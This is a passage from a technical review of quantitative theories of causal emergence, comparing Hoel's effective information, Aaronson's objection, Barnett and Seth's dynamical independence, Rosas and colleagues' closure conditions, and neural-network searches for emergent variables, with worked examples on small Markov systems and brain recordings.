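Hoel demonstrates the search on the eight-state system from the start of this report. Each of the first seven states leads to any of those seven with equal probability, and the eighth always leads to itself.

The EI of the ungrouped states is calculated with the system set to each of the eight equally often. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the eight, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state removes all of that uncertainty if the system is in the eighth state, but leaves log₂ 7 = 2.807 bits if it is in one of the other seven. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.807 = 2.456 bits, so EI is 3 − 2.456 = 0.544 bits, which Hoel gives as 0.55.

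The seven states can be merged into one group. Setting the system to this group means choosing each of its seven states equally often. The group always leads back to itself, and so does the eighth state. If each is set half the time, the present group fully determines which of two equally likely groups comes next, so EI is 1 bit. Causal emergence is the difference between this and the EI of the ungrouped system, 0.456 bits.

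Other groupings are also more informative than the parts. For example, we can divide the seven states into groups of four and three, leave the eighth alone, and set the system to each of the three groups a third of the time. The groups of four and three lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so the intervention determines only whether the system is in the eighth state, which has a probability of 1/3. This gives 0.918 bits. The result depends only on the number of groups, not their sizes.

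| Groups made from the seven states | Weight on the eighth state | EI in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Seven (no grouping) | 1/8 | 0.544 |
| Four | 1/5 | 0.722 |
| Two | 1/3 | 0.918 |
| One | 1/2 | 1 |

Seven states can be grouped in 877 ways, and every grouping except the one that leaves all the states separate scores higher than the original seven-state description. A positive gain therefore does little to narrow the choice of scale. Looking for the maximum score narrows it further, and in this example only the two-group description reaches that maximum.

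The merged states need not behave identically. Hoel gives an uneven version in which the seven states have different transition probabilities. The parts then have an EI of 0.81 bits and the two-group description still has 1 bit, so the search merges the seven states anyway. The system need not be noisy either. In a deterministic network of six AND gates, grouping raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits because many states lead to the same next state and grouping removes that overlap.

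The result also depends on which kinds of macro-model the search includes. Hoel allows a macro-model to leave out states. In another of his eight-state systems, six states move to any of the eight at random, and each of the other two always leads back to itself. EI is 0.63 bits for the full system and 1 bit for a model that includes only the two stable states. He reports that the highest EI rises as the analyst allows more kinds of modelling choices.

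### The number of groupings

Even when grouping is the only operation, the number of possible groupings grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, following the Bell numbers. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) count 4,140 groupings of eight states.

| On/off parts | States | Groupings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,140 |
| 4 | 16 | About 10.5 billion |
| 5 | 32 | About 10²⁶ |

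A computer that checked a million groupings per second would take about three hours for a system with four parts and about four trillion years for one with five.

A greedy search avoids most of this work. It starts from the ungrouped states, tries merging every pair, keeps the merger with the best score, and repeats until one group remains. A single run computes 84 scores for eight states and 680 for sixteen. Jansma and Hoel use a version that follows several promising mergers at once. These searches can find the best grouping only if it can be reached through mergers that each score well, which is often a reasonable assumption but not guaranteed.

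*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) cites further shortcuts, including spectral clustering, which Griebenow, Klein and Hoel proposed for networks in 2019. Spectral clustering uses the main eigenvectors of a matrix of the network's connections to place each node in a space, then groups the nodes that are close together. Using it here means assuming that nodes with similar patterns of connection belong in the same macro-state.

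A method by Jiang Zhang and colleagues estimates how much EI a grouping could gain without trying any groupings. It breaks the transition table into independent components, whose strengths are called singular values, and subtracts the average strength of all the components from the average of those above a threshold. In the eight-state system, two components have strength 1 and six have strength 0, so the result is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A difference this large indicates that the table has far more states than it needs, but the analyst still has to find out which states to merge. The analyst also has to choose the threshold, and that choice matters more with real data, where few strengths are exactly zero.

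Researchers have also trained neural networks to look for high-EI variables, as in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023).

All these methods reduce the computation needed for the search. Most of the criticism is about whether the highest EI is the right thing to look for, which is a separate question.

### Where the extra bits come from

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the best-known objection, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, in 2017. It uses a variant of the example in which the first seven states all lead to state 1. The EI is again 0.544 bits for the parts and 1 bit for the two groups. Aaronson calls the difference "a normalization issue".

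Equal weights on eight states put 7/8 of the total on the group of seven and 1/8 on the eighth state. The theory discards those figures at the macro level and gives each group 1/2. If the groups keep the weights they inherit, the macro score is

7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.544 bits

which is exactly the score of the parts. Aaronson argues that this must hold in general, because reducing a state to its group can never add information.

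Hoel does not dispute the arithmetic. In his 2016 account, the re-weighting is the mechanism of causal emergence. He compares causal emergence to using a code on a noisy telephone line, where a sender gets more information through by using only the signals that the receiver can tell apart. The disagreement is over whether the higher figure describes the system or the way someone chose to test it.

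Aaronson is not the only critic. Hoel lists Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee's 2022 paper among the criticisms of equal weights. Joe Dewhurst's 2021 objection concerns what EI means. In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) summarise it as the suggestion that EI captures only "explanatory" causation rather than real causation.

The dispute sometimes makes no difference to an analyst who just wants a macro-variable. In the original eight-state system, all 877 groupings that keep the eighth state separate score 0.544 bits under inherited weights. The coarsest of them is the two-group description, so asking for the shortest description that loses no information gives the same answer as Hoel's search. In the uneven version, the two weightings lead to different scales because the grouping discards differences that help to predict the next state.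 The parts score 0.81 bits, while the two groups score 1 bit with equal weights and only 0.544 bits with inherited ones.

Hoel's main reply is that causation should not depend on how often things happen. Comolatti and Hoel give the example of a light switch. If the weights followed observed frequencies, the switch's power over the bulb would vary with the habits of the people in the house. Likewise, a system that settles into one state and stays there would contain no causation, since no other state would be observed.

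This is a good argument against observed frequencies, but Aaronson doesn't ask for them. He gives his eight states equal weights and asks only that the weights on the groups agree with those. Hoel comes closer to answering him in his 2025 paper, where he writes that if groups inherited their weights from the states within them, assessing a switch and a bulb would mean weighting by the number of atoms in each.

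The eight-state system partly supports Hoel here. Suppose a more careful observer finds that the eighth state is really seven states that shuffle among themselves. The two-group description stays the same, but the inherited weights change from 7/8 and 1/8 to 1/2 each. The macro score under those weights rises from 0.544 to 1 bit, while Hoel's macro score is 1 bit both before and after the change.

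The EI of the parts also rises, from 0.544 to 1 bit, which is a problem for Hoel because causal emergence falls from 0.456 bits to zero. Adding interchangeable states to only one side increases causal emergence instead. Hoel shows that as the number of shuffling states grows, the EI of the parts approaches zero while the EI of the two groups stays at 1 bit. With 999 shuffling states and one that never changes, the EI of the parts is about 0.011 bits. Equal weights keep the macro EI from depending on how detailed the microscopic description is, but the gain over the parts, which the theory calls emergence, still depends on it.

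The eight-state system also illustrates Rosas and colleagues' objection about transitions that never occur. No run crosses between the seven states and the eighth, so the full bit comes from comparing two situations that never appear in the same recording.

Comolatti and Hoel concede that equal weights can give absurd results. If a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, equal weights give the possibility that the Queen of England watered it the same weight as the possibility that your friend did. They think equal weights work well once someone has narrowed the model to sensible possibilities, as with a set of logic gates. They recommend a compromise that considers only states close to the current one. Three years later, Hoel again recommended equal weights.

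The analyst therefore has to decide which states are sensible enough to include. This decision is easier to see when the variables are continuous. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) spreads the interventions evenly over a range of width L for each variable, so the analyst must first set the limits of that range.

Comolatti and Hoel also accept that overall EI shows no emergence when the weights follow observed frequencies. They reply that individual transitions can still be stronger at the macro level, and that the other measures of causation they tested show emergence under those weights. These points do little to justify the search, which ranks groupings by overall EI.

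### Why plain EI misses parity

Re-weighting has no effect when all the groups are the same size, because equal weights on the states already give equal weights on the groups. By Aaronson's argument, a grouping can therefore raise plain EI only if its groups differ in size.

That is why parity, with four even and four odd states, gains nothing. Hoel gives a more general reason. If every row of the transition table contains the same probabilities in a different order, and all the columns have the same total, then no grouping can be more informative than the ungrouped states. The parity system meets this condition, and 87 of its 4,140 groupings, including the ungrouped states and the grouping by number of ones, tie at 0.531 bits.

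In 2025 Hoel presented a similar case as a fault in EI. His system has two blocks of four states and moves at random within whichever block it starts in. The two-block description is the natural one, yet EI is 1 bit for both the eight individual states and the two blocks.

His remedy is to divide EI by its largest possible value, the log of the number of states. *Flickering Emergences* uses this normalised EI to state Hoel and colleagues' criterion for emergence, which is that it must be higher at the macro level than at the micro level.

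| Description of the parity system | Number of states | EI in bits | EI ÷ log₂(number of states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | 8 | 0.531 | 0.177 |
| Number of ones | 4 | 0.531 | 0.266 |
| Parity and first bit | 4 | 0.531 | 0.266 |
| Parity | 2 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Normalised EI ranks parity above the other three descriptions, which Ψ does not distinguish. No other grouping of the eight states scores as high, so an exhaustive search would find parity without anyone having to propose it first. Zhang's singular-value shortcut also gives a positive result, 0.675, even though the gain in plain EI that it is meant to estimate is zero.

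Dividing by the size term strongly favors small descriptions. A two-state variable that predicts itself perfectly scores 1, while a 256-state variable that carries 7.9 of a possible 8 bits scores 0.99, although it contains almost eight times as much information. Hoel suggests putting the size term back if the analyst wants a detailed model. This is sensible, but the analyst then has to choose between two scoring rules, and the parity system shows emergence under only one of them.

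Dividing also changes the dispute over weights, because it produces a gain even under Aaronson's inherited weights, as Hoel claims for his revised theory. In the original eight-state system, the normalised score with these weights is 0.544 ÷ 3 = 0.181 for the parts and 0.544 ÷ 1 = 0.544 for the two groups. The number of bits is the same at both levels, so the whole gain comes from dividing by a smaller number. It is hard to see how this differs from saying that the two-group description is an efficient compression, and Hoel's stated aim is to show that macroscales add something beyond compression.

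### A path through the scales

This revised theory is called Causal Emergence 2.0. Hoel builds its score from two quantities that each run from 0 to 1. *Determinism* is high when each state has few possible successors, and *specificity* is high when different states lead to different successors. Their sum minus 1 equals the normalised EI in the table above. Hoel also offers a version based on two simpler probabilities, which measure how sufficient and how necessary each cause is for its effect.

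The larger change is that the theory now measures the contribution of each scale along a path instead of selecting a single best scale. The path starts with the ungrouped states and merges more of them at each step until it reaches a coarse description. Each scale's contribution is the amount by which it raises the score. In the original eight-state system, a path could merge the first two states, then add the third, and so on up to the seventh.

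| Number of groups | Score | Gain over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.181 | – |
| 7 | 0.211 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.311 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.406 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.421 |

The total gain is 0.819, and the final merger contributes just over half of it. Hoel calls such a system "top-heavy". He also measures how evenly the gains spread along the path, which he calls *emergent complexity*. Of two closely matched eight-state systems, the one without intermediate structure had an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits, and the one with it had 2.07 bits.

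The seven states in this example are interchangeable, so the order in which the analyst merges them does not change the gain at any step. In most systems the order matters, so the credit a scale receives depends on the path. Hoel admits that the theory "assumes a particular chosen" path and that he had no method for combining the results of different paths. The journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, also defines its results along a path.

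Hoel offers a rule for choosing the path. The analyst generates every possible grouping, discards those that misrepresent the system's behaviour, and finds the one with the highest score, taking the most detailed if several tie. The path is the longest route to that grouping. This removes some discretion but again requires a search of every grouping, which Hoel acknowledges is not feasible for larger systems.

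The check for misrepresentation starts the system in each state and compares what the micro- and macro-descriptions predict over the next five steps. In the parity system, majority fails this check because the macro-description gives a majority of ones a 60% chance of continuing, while the true chance is 70% from 011 and 30% from 111. This version of the theory requires a macro-description to pass the check, but passing is not enough, since Hoel argues that a faithful macro-description may still add no causal strength.

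For larger systems, he suggests merging states until the gains become negligible, but he warns that the search could stop too early at a local peak.

### Comparing every path

Six months later, Jansma and Hoel removed the need to choose a path. They score every grouping, then compare each score with the highest score among all the more detailed groupings that could be merged further to produce it. They keep a grouping only if its score is higher, and its contribution is the difference between the two scores. They call the groupings they keep the *emergent hierarchy*.

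Jansma and Hoel's introductory example has five states: one source, two that form a cycle and two sinks. Of the 52 possible groupings, five remain. The grouping that separates source, cycle and sinks contributes the most, and they describe it as the intuitively "correct" scale. This result is reassuring for such a small system, though they judge correctness by their own understanding of how they built the system.

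Groupings with the same number of groups can score very differently. In a six-state system, the ungrouped states score 0.63. One division into three groups lowers the score to 0.13, while another, which pairs the right states, raises it to 0.84.

The rule doesn't always leave a short list. In the original eight-state system, a grouping beats every more detailed one below it exactly when it keeps the eighth state separate, so the rule retains 877 of the 4,140 groupings, more than a fifth. An analyst who wanted one variable could take the two-group description, which makes the largest contribution, 0.421. But choosing the largest contribution is an extra rule, and according to the theory, several scales can matter at once.

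Jansma and Hoel also run the procedure in reverse and design systems in which only one macroscale contributes. They build these systems from cycles of states, where the system moves to the next state with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. Merging part of a cycle doesn't simplify its behaviour, but merging the whole cycle turns it into a single state that always leads to itself. With the right arrangement of cycles, only one macroscale out of 877 possible scales in a seven-state system contributes. Such systems are a hard test for the shortcuts, because a search that stops when merging brings no further gain would stop at the first merger and miss that macroscale.

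To study larger systems, they used the greedy search on simulated networks of 40 nodes, treating each node as a state. They varied how strongly new nodes prefer to connect to nodes that already have many links. With a weak preference, the contributions clustered near the ungrouped states, and with a strong one they moved towards the coarsest descriptions. Emergent complexity peaked around the level of preference that produces "scale-free" networks. These results depend on which paths the greedy search followed, because 40 states have too many possible groupings to check them all.

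Removing the path leaves the other choices in place. Jansma and Hoel still weight states equally at every scale, and they assume the microscale is well defined and its transition probabilities are known exactly. They also dropped the check for misrepresentation, which they report made no significant difference, though they don't show the data. They describe their results as proof of principle. Their largest system has 40 states, fewer than the 64 in a system of six on/off parts.

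## Selecting variables that predict themselves

A search for the highest EI ranks descriptions by how much an experimenter could learn from setting the system's state. Another approach is to look for a variable whose future can't be predicted any better by adding information about the parts to the variable's own past. Barnett and Seth turned this idea into a criterion and a search method in *Dynamical independence* (2021), which *Physical Review E* published in 2023.

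### What the parts add to V's own past

Their measure is *transfer entropy*, the amount by which one process's past improves predictions of a second process beyond what the second process's own past allows. Taken from the parts to a macro-variable V, it is

dependence of V = H(V′ | past of V) − H(V′ | past of V and past of the parts)

The first term is the uncertainty about V's next value given only V's past, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the past of every part as well. Barnett and Seth call the difference the *dynamical dependence* of V. If it is zero, V is *dynamically independent*, and an analyst can write a complete law for V, possibly a probabilistic one, without mentioning the parts.

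Barnett and Seth give the example of a galaxy of stars moving under Newtonian gravity. The positions and momenta of all the stars can be reduced to their mass-weighted average position and total momentum. The pulls between stars cancel in pairs, so the total momentum stays constant and the average position moves in a straight line at a steady speed. These two quantities are therefore enough to predict their own future indefinitely, and knowing where each star is would not improve the prediction. The average position of a random half of the stars follows no such law, because the other half pulls on them. Barnett and Seth write that an arbitrary coarse-graining will "almost certainly" lack this self-predictive property.

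The galaxy in this example is isolated. For a system with outside influences, the measure includes the environment's past in both terms, so that a gust of wind hitting a flock doesn't count as information from the birds.

A low score is desirable here, which reverses an earlier proposal by Seth. In 2010 he defined a measure of emergence that rises with the transfer entropy from the parts to V, to ensure that V is related to them. Barnett and Seth point out that, in information-theoretic form, the older measure equals dynamical dependence for any coarse-grained variable, so the two proposals give opposite interpretations of the same quantity.

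### The same result under every lossless description

Ψ and the emergence capacity can change when an analyst divides the same system into different parts. Transfer entropy doesn't change if the analyst recodes the parts or V one-to-one. In the three-bit parity system, parity has the same dependence under all 40,320 ways of labelling the eight states, including those in which parity is itself one of the bits. The microscopic partition therefore doesn't affect transfer entropy, but the choice of what to record can, because an observer who leaves out the third bit loses information.

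If V is independent of the parts, and a coarser variable computed from V is independent of V, then the coarser variable is also independent of the parts. A system may therefore have several independent variables, nested inside one another.

### Searching a linear system

Many complex systems have no exactly independent variable, so Barnett and Seth look for the variables with the least dependence at each scale. They do this for linear systems, where each part's next value is a weighted sum of past values plus noise. V consists of m different weighted sums of the n parts. Sets of weights that span the same m-dimensional subspace give variables with the same information, so the search is over subspaces, each specified by m(n − m) numbers.

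If the system's next state depends directly on its last p states, exact independence imposes p × m(n − m) equations on m(n − m) unknowns. When p = 1, there are as many equations as unknowns, and Barnett and Seth expect solutions at every scale. With a longer memory, there are more equations than unknowns, so a typical system has no exact solution.

They tested the search on a system of nine variables with seven steps of memory. For m = 2 this gives 98 equations in 14 unknowns, so they had to design the system to have solutions. The variables form three groups: 1 and 2, 3 to 6, and 7 to 9. The first group influences the second and the second influences the third, with no influence in the other direction. The first two variables therefore don't depend on the other seven, and the first six don't depend on the last three.

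Each run of the search started from a random subspace and made small random changes, keeping those that did not increase the dependence. The steps grew after a success and shrank after a failure. With 100 runs at each value of m from 1 to 8, the search reached zero dependence only at m = 2 and m = 6, where it recovered the two subspaces that Barnett and Seth had built into the system. Many other runs stopped at local minima, which Barnett and Seth include in the system's "emergence portrait". One of these was a five-dimensional variable that came close to independence. In 2021 the method could handle about 20 variables in under a day on a workstation, or perhaps 100 with a preliminary search that required less computation.

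The two-dimensional solution consists of two of the nine parts, which the other seven do not influence. Barnett and Seth show that every independent variable is, in some coordinate system, a set of coordinates that receives no information from the rest. The search therefore finds subsystems that run on their own, and the criterion does not require them to be collective.

The analyst still has to choose the number of dimensions (unless the report covers all of them), which local minima to report, and a threshold for "nearly independent". Barnett and Seth suggest treating a dependence as small if it is statistically insignificant, but under that rule more variables would pass with a shorter recording.

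The class of allowed mappings may matter most. Barnett and Seth warn that a linear search may return variables with no natural relation to a nonlinear system. In the parity system, no bit is correlated with any later bit, so all three bits are noise in a linear model. Every weighted sum of them has a dependence of zero in that model, so the search would have no basis for choosing among the sums.

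### Constants, conserved quantities and noise

A dependence of zero means that the parts cannot improve the prediction of V, but the prediction may be trivial or useless. For example, a constant has zero dependence because its future value is already certain.

Conserved quantities pass for nearly the same reason, and Barnett and Seth acknowledge that the galaxy's variables trivially predict themselves. They find that in smooth deterministic systems in continuous time, every independent variable is built from conserved quantities and at most one other quantity, which advances like a clock. Looking for emergent variables in such a system therefore amounts to the much older problem of finding its conserved quantities.

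Pure noise can also pass. In one of their examples, the second of two variables is fresh noise at every step and feeds into the first. It is independent of the whole system, although it is unpredictable. In a modified version, the second variable also includes some of the noise that hit the first variable one step earlier. Viewed alone, it still looks like pure noise, but it fails because the first variable's past now helps predict it.

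Barnett and Seth count this as a strength, because an analyst who finds a random component learns something about the system and can set that component aside. That is reasonable for exploring a system, but choosing a single macro-variable requires a further condition, such as a minimum amount of information that V must carry about its own future.

### Causal states

Computational mechanics, which grew out of James Crutchfield's work, starts from the system's whole future instead of V's. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes causal states as the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps all the predictive power of the full past.

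In the parity system, the next state has the same probabilities after 000, 011, 101 and 110, whatever happened earlier. The four odd states share a different set of probabilities, so the system has two causal states, even and odd. An analyst can find parity by comparing the rows of the transition table, without proposing candidate macro-variables or scoring them.

The causal states are also unique. Rosas and colleagues prove that any other grouping that predicts equally well subdivides them. If there were two minimal groupings, each would have to subdivide the other, so they would be the same. The causal states are unique only for a given choice of what the observer records. Someone who records only the first two bits sees a series of fair coin flips, so all pasts fall into a single causal state.

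The smallest lossless summary can still be very large. The 2024 paper includes an example of a ring of on/off cells in which each cell's next value is the parity of itself and its two neighbours. In a ring of ten cells, each of the 1,024 states leads to a different successor, so every state is its own causal state. The parity of the whole ring is a one-bit variable with a very simple law, since it never changes. But it isn't the causal state, because it discards nine of the ten bits that determine the ring's future.

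In 2003, Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore proposed a way to compare such levels. As Barnett and Seth summarise it, a macro-variable is emergent if its causal states predict its future more efficiently than the causal states of the parts predict theirs. If efficiency means bits predicted per bit of memory, the ring and its parity are equally efficient. The ring uses ten bits of memory to predict ten bits, and the parity uses one to predict one.

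### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues look instead for variables that are self-contained the way software is. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the details of individual transistors.

The definition uses two groupings for each V. The first sorts V's own pasts by what they predict about V, which gives V's causal states. The second sorts the pasts of the parts by what they predict about V.

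| Type of closure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Informational | The parts' past predicts V's future no better than V's own past does |
| Causal | The two groupings match, so V registers every distinction among the parts that affects its future |
| Computational | V's causal states are a coarse-graining of the whole system's causal states |

Informational closure is Barnett and Seth's condition, stated for any number of future steps. Rosas and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to causal closure. When V is computed from the present state alone, either condition also implies computational closure.

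The reverse implication fails, because a variable can be computationally closed without being informationally closed. Consider a system with four states, in which states 1 and 3 lead to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. Let V record whether the system is in the first two states or the last two. The sequence of V's values is a series of independent fair coin flips, so V has a single causal state. A single state is trivially a coarse-graining of any set of states, so V is computationally closed. But the system's current state fully determines V's next value, which V's own past does not help predict. Knowing the current state therefore adds one bit of information about that value, so V is not informationally closed.

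Rosas and colleagues say that causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if the analyst has observed the whole system. Otherwise, the closure is "causal" only in Granger's weaker, predictive sense.

In the *Ehrenfest model*, a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers, the number of molecules in the first chamber is a closed variable that is neither constant nor pure noise. At each step, the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If the first chamber holds z molecules, the count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. The count is closed because these probabilities depend on how many molecules are in the first chamber, not on which ones. For 40 molecules, the count replaces about a trillion states with 41. Setting the count gives as much control over later counts as placing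 every molecule individually.

Constants and noise also satisfy informational and causal closure. Rosas and colleagues deal with them by comparing the causal states of closed variables instead of the variables themselves. Noise and constants each have only one causal state, so they classify both as computationally trivial. Two variables that are copies of each other count as one. Conserved quantities can be trivial or non-trivial. The ring's parity is non-trivial because it stores one bit about how the ring started. If each cell instead takes the parity of itself and one neighbour, the ring's parity is even after the first step whatever its starting state, so it is trivial.

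This step shortens the list considerably in the parity system. Of the 4,140 groupings of its eight states, only 356 are closed, in line with Barnett and Seth's remark about arbitrary coarse-grainings. In 225 of the closed groupings, no group mixes even and odd states, and all 225 have the same two causal states. In the other 131, which include the constant and the first bit, every group contains as many even states as odd ones. These groupings carry no information about the future, so each has just one causal state. The 356 groupings therefore reduce to two distinct entries, parity and a constant.

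That reduction depends on knowing the transition probabilities exactly. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to using their theory on real data is that causal states are hard to estimate in large systems.

### Where closure and Ψ disagree

Barnett and Seth describe the 2020 definition of causal emergence as "almost the obverse" of theirs. The parity system shows the difference when the analysis uses one step of history.

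| V | Information V carries about V′ | Information all three bits carry about V′ | Dependence | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Number of ones | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Majority value | 0.029 | 0.119 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| First bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Majority passes under Ψ, which compares V with each part separately, but fails under closure, which compares V with all the parts together. A longer history of majority values reduces the dependence, to 0.078 bit with two steps, but cannot eliminate it because no series of majority values determines the parity with certainty.

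The results for the first bit are the opposite. It is closed because nothing predicts its next value, so the other bits predict it no better than its own current value does. The 2020 definition excludes it because it is computed from a single part.

An analyst could require both zero dependence and a positive Ψ. This removes majority, the constant and the single bits, and leaves the 225 groupings that keep even and odd states apart. All 225 have the same Ψ, 0.531. Choosing the coarsest gives parity, but that requires a third rule.

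Like Ψ, closure does not require the parts to interact. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) applies Ψ to the centre of mass of a group of random walkers. When many walkers move without influencing one another, Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, so the centre of mass counts as emergent and causally decoupled. The paper attributes this to the autonomy of the centre of mass, which follows its own random walk. For the same reason, the centre of mass should pass the closure test, since the walkers' individual positions don't help predict its next step. The molecules in the Ehrenfest model do not influence one another either, and their count is closed.

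### Whether a closed scale contributes anything

Hoel objects that closure, like his own check for misrepresentation, shows only that a macro-description is valid, not that it adds causal strength. In his example, each of eight states always leads back to itself. Dividing them into two groups of four gives a perfectly closed variable. But each state already determines its successor, and no two states share a successor, so grouping cannot strengthen the causal relationships. Causal Emergence 2.0 therefore gives the two-group scale a contribution of zero.

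The example also shows that closure can fail to single out a variable. However the analyst groups the eight states, the system never leaves the group it starts in, so all 4,140 groupings are closed. Comparing causal states doesn't shorten the list, because each state is its own causal state and every grouping keeps a different set of distinctions.

*Software in the natural world* appeared the year before Hoel made this objection, but it contains the basis of an answer. Rosas and colleagues define the causes of V as the smallest set of distinctions that make a difference to V's future. On this view a macro-variable must contain all the distinctions that matter for its own future, but it need not be a stronger cause than the parts. People can then simulate it exactly without the parts and control it without adjusting them. The two-group variable in Hoel's example meets this standard, because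 setting the group fixes it permanently. Rosas and colleagues would also classify it as non-trivial if the system could start in either group, since it would then store one bit about the starting point. The dispute is therefore largely about whether being self-contained is enough for emergence or whether the macro-scale must also strengthen causation.

Hoel also objects that dynamical dependence uses mutual information, which varies with how often each state occurs. This is a fair point about dependences above zero. The 0.090 bit for majority assumes that all eight states are equally common, and a different mix would change it. A finding of exact closure is more robust. When the next state depends only on the present one, as in the parity system, a grouping is closed if all the states in a group have the same probabilities of moving to each group. These probabilities do not depend on how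 often the system visits each state. In a recording, however, an analyst can check this only for states that occur, so a variable may appear closed because the system never entered the states that would have shown otherwise.

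## Training a neural network to find the variable

An exhaustive search of groupings becomes impractical at about five on/off parts, and Barnett and Seth's linear search has no basis for picking out parity. A neural network can get around both limits because it can approximate almost any function of the parts, and training adjusts that function in small steps instead of trying every possibility. The analyst chooses a measure on which a good macro-variable should score highly, and training changes the network until its output does.

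*Learning Causally Emergent Representations* (Kaplanis, Mediano and Rosas, 2023) used Ψ as the score and tested this approach on synthetic data. *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data* (McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues, 2024) added a way to learn several variables from one system and applied the method to brain recordings.

### Turning Ψ into a training score

The method has five steps:

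1. A network called the *encoder* takes the state of all the parts at one moment and outputs V. V supervenes on the parts automatically, because the encoder computes it from them.
2. A second network, a *critic*, estimates how much information V carries about its own next value. The critic sees real pairs of successive values and mismatched pairs, and learns to give the real ones higher scores. The better it can tell them apart, the higher the estimate.
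3. Each part gets its own critic, which estimates how much information that part carries about V's next value.
4. The encoder changes in the direction that raises the first estimate minus the sum of the others, which is Ψ. The critics train for several steps between changes to the encoder.
5. After training, the analyst freezes the encoder, retrains the critics and computes Ψ with the correction for information that all the parts share. If the result is positive, the analyst accepts V as emergent.

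The critics are necessary because training the encoder requires knowing how a small change in it would affect the score, and most estimators of mutual information do not provide this.

The encoder can raise its score by finding a variable that the individual parts don't predict, or one whose connection to the parts the critics fail to detect. To guard against the second case, McSharry and colleagues make the critics larger and faster to learn than the encoder, and train them for a while before the encoder starts.

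The final check reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. By design, a critic's estimate should not exceed the true value, so any error in the subtracted terms pushes Ψ up. An average shortfall of 0.02 per electrode, across 64 electrodes, would add 1.28 to Ψ. The correction for shared information cancels most of this error if the critics underestimate by the same amount for every electrode, but not if the amount varies. McSharry and colleagues also tried estimators that err toward a lower Ψ, but found them less effective than changing the encoder's design.

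### A test with a known answer

Their synthetic system closely resembles the three-bit parity system but has six bits. At each step, the parity of the first five bits stays the same with probability 0.99, and so does the sixth bit on its own. Parity and the sixth bit each carry 0.919 bit of information about their own future. Parity has a Ψ of 0.919, while the sixth bit has a Ψ of zero because it is one of the parts.

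The trained encoder reached the correct value of Ψ. McSharry and colleagues then trained a decoder to read known quantities from V. The decoder recovered parity with high accuracy but not the sixth bit. They got similar results when they lowered both probabilities to 0.9, which gives parity the same 0.531 bit as in the three-bit system.

Two controls indicate that the subtracted terms matter. An encoder trained only to make V predict itself captured the sixth bit and missed parity. A standard recurrent network trained to predict the next state did the same, and its corrected Ψ was zero. Parity and the sixth bit are equally predictable, so neither control's training objective favored parity, and the sixth bit is much easier to find. Combining the recurrent network's internal state with the learned V gave more information about the next state than either gave alone.

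The decoder's success shows that V contains parity, but V may also contain other information. As in the three-bit system, the number of ones (here, among the first five bits) has the same Ψ as parity, and a decoder could read parity from it. Including the sixth bit alongside parity does not change Ψ either, because the extra self-prediction and the extra subtraction cancel. The training score therefore has many equally good solutions, and the encoder's architecture and starting point determine which one it reaches.

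To find a second variable, McSharry and colleagues froze the first encoder and trained another with a penalty for any information its output shared with the first V. The second encoder learned a variable they had not planned for, the parity of all six bits, which combines the parity of the first five with the sixth bit. It stays the same with probability 0.98, so its Ψ is slightly lower, at 0.86.

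### Gliders and brain recordings

McSharry and colleagues also used a Game of Life board of 15 by 15 cells with a single glider, a pattern that cycles through four shapes as it moves. The learned V had a positive corrected Ψ. A decoder could identify the glider's current shape from V 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 35% for a V trained only to predict itself. The decoder could not locate the glider better than chance. V therefore contains some information about the glider's shape, but much of what it contains remains unexplained.

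The brain data came from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain, magnetic recordings (MEG) from healthy people, and fMRI scans of 100 people, with each scan divided into 100 brain regions.

| Recording | Ψ during training | Corrected Ψ after retraining the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque electrodes | 0.8 ± 0.12 | 1.2 ± 0.19 |
| Human MEG | 3.0 ± 0.30 | 2.6 ± 0.52 |
| Human fMRI | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 3.3 ± 0.44 |

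All six values are positive. The MEG value is lower in the last column, which is slightly odd because the correction, if calculated exactly, can only add to Ψ. The error ranges overlap, so the drop may be noise, but it would also happen if the encoder had exploited weak critics during training.

The original encoder consistently failed to find an emergent variable in the macaque data, although Rosas and colleagues had already reported one there. McSharry and colleagues found one after adding *skip connections*, which carry the input past some of the encoder's layers unchanged. With these connections, even the untrained encoder's output predicted its own future well, because brain signals change slowly. The method then worked even without the term that rewards self-prediction, so training only had to remove what single electrodes reveal about V's future. Much of V's self-prediction thus came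 from the smoothness of the recordings and the design of the encoder.

As a control for the fMRI result, McSharry and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict the next scan. Its internal summary had a corrected Ψ of −28, and they conclude that the network had not learned an emergent variable. A negative score does not justify that conclusion, especially with 100 overlapping brain regions and only one layer of correction. The shuffled wrist positions in the 2020 macaque study were a more informative control. McSharry and colleagues say they make no statistical claims and aim only to show that a learned variable can meet the condition.

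### Maximising EI while keeping predictions accurate

Mingzhe Yang and colleagues instead built their method, Neural Information Squeezer Plus (NIS+), around Hoel's measure, and they describe it in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*.

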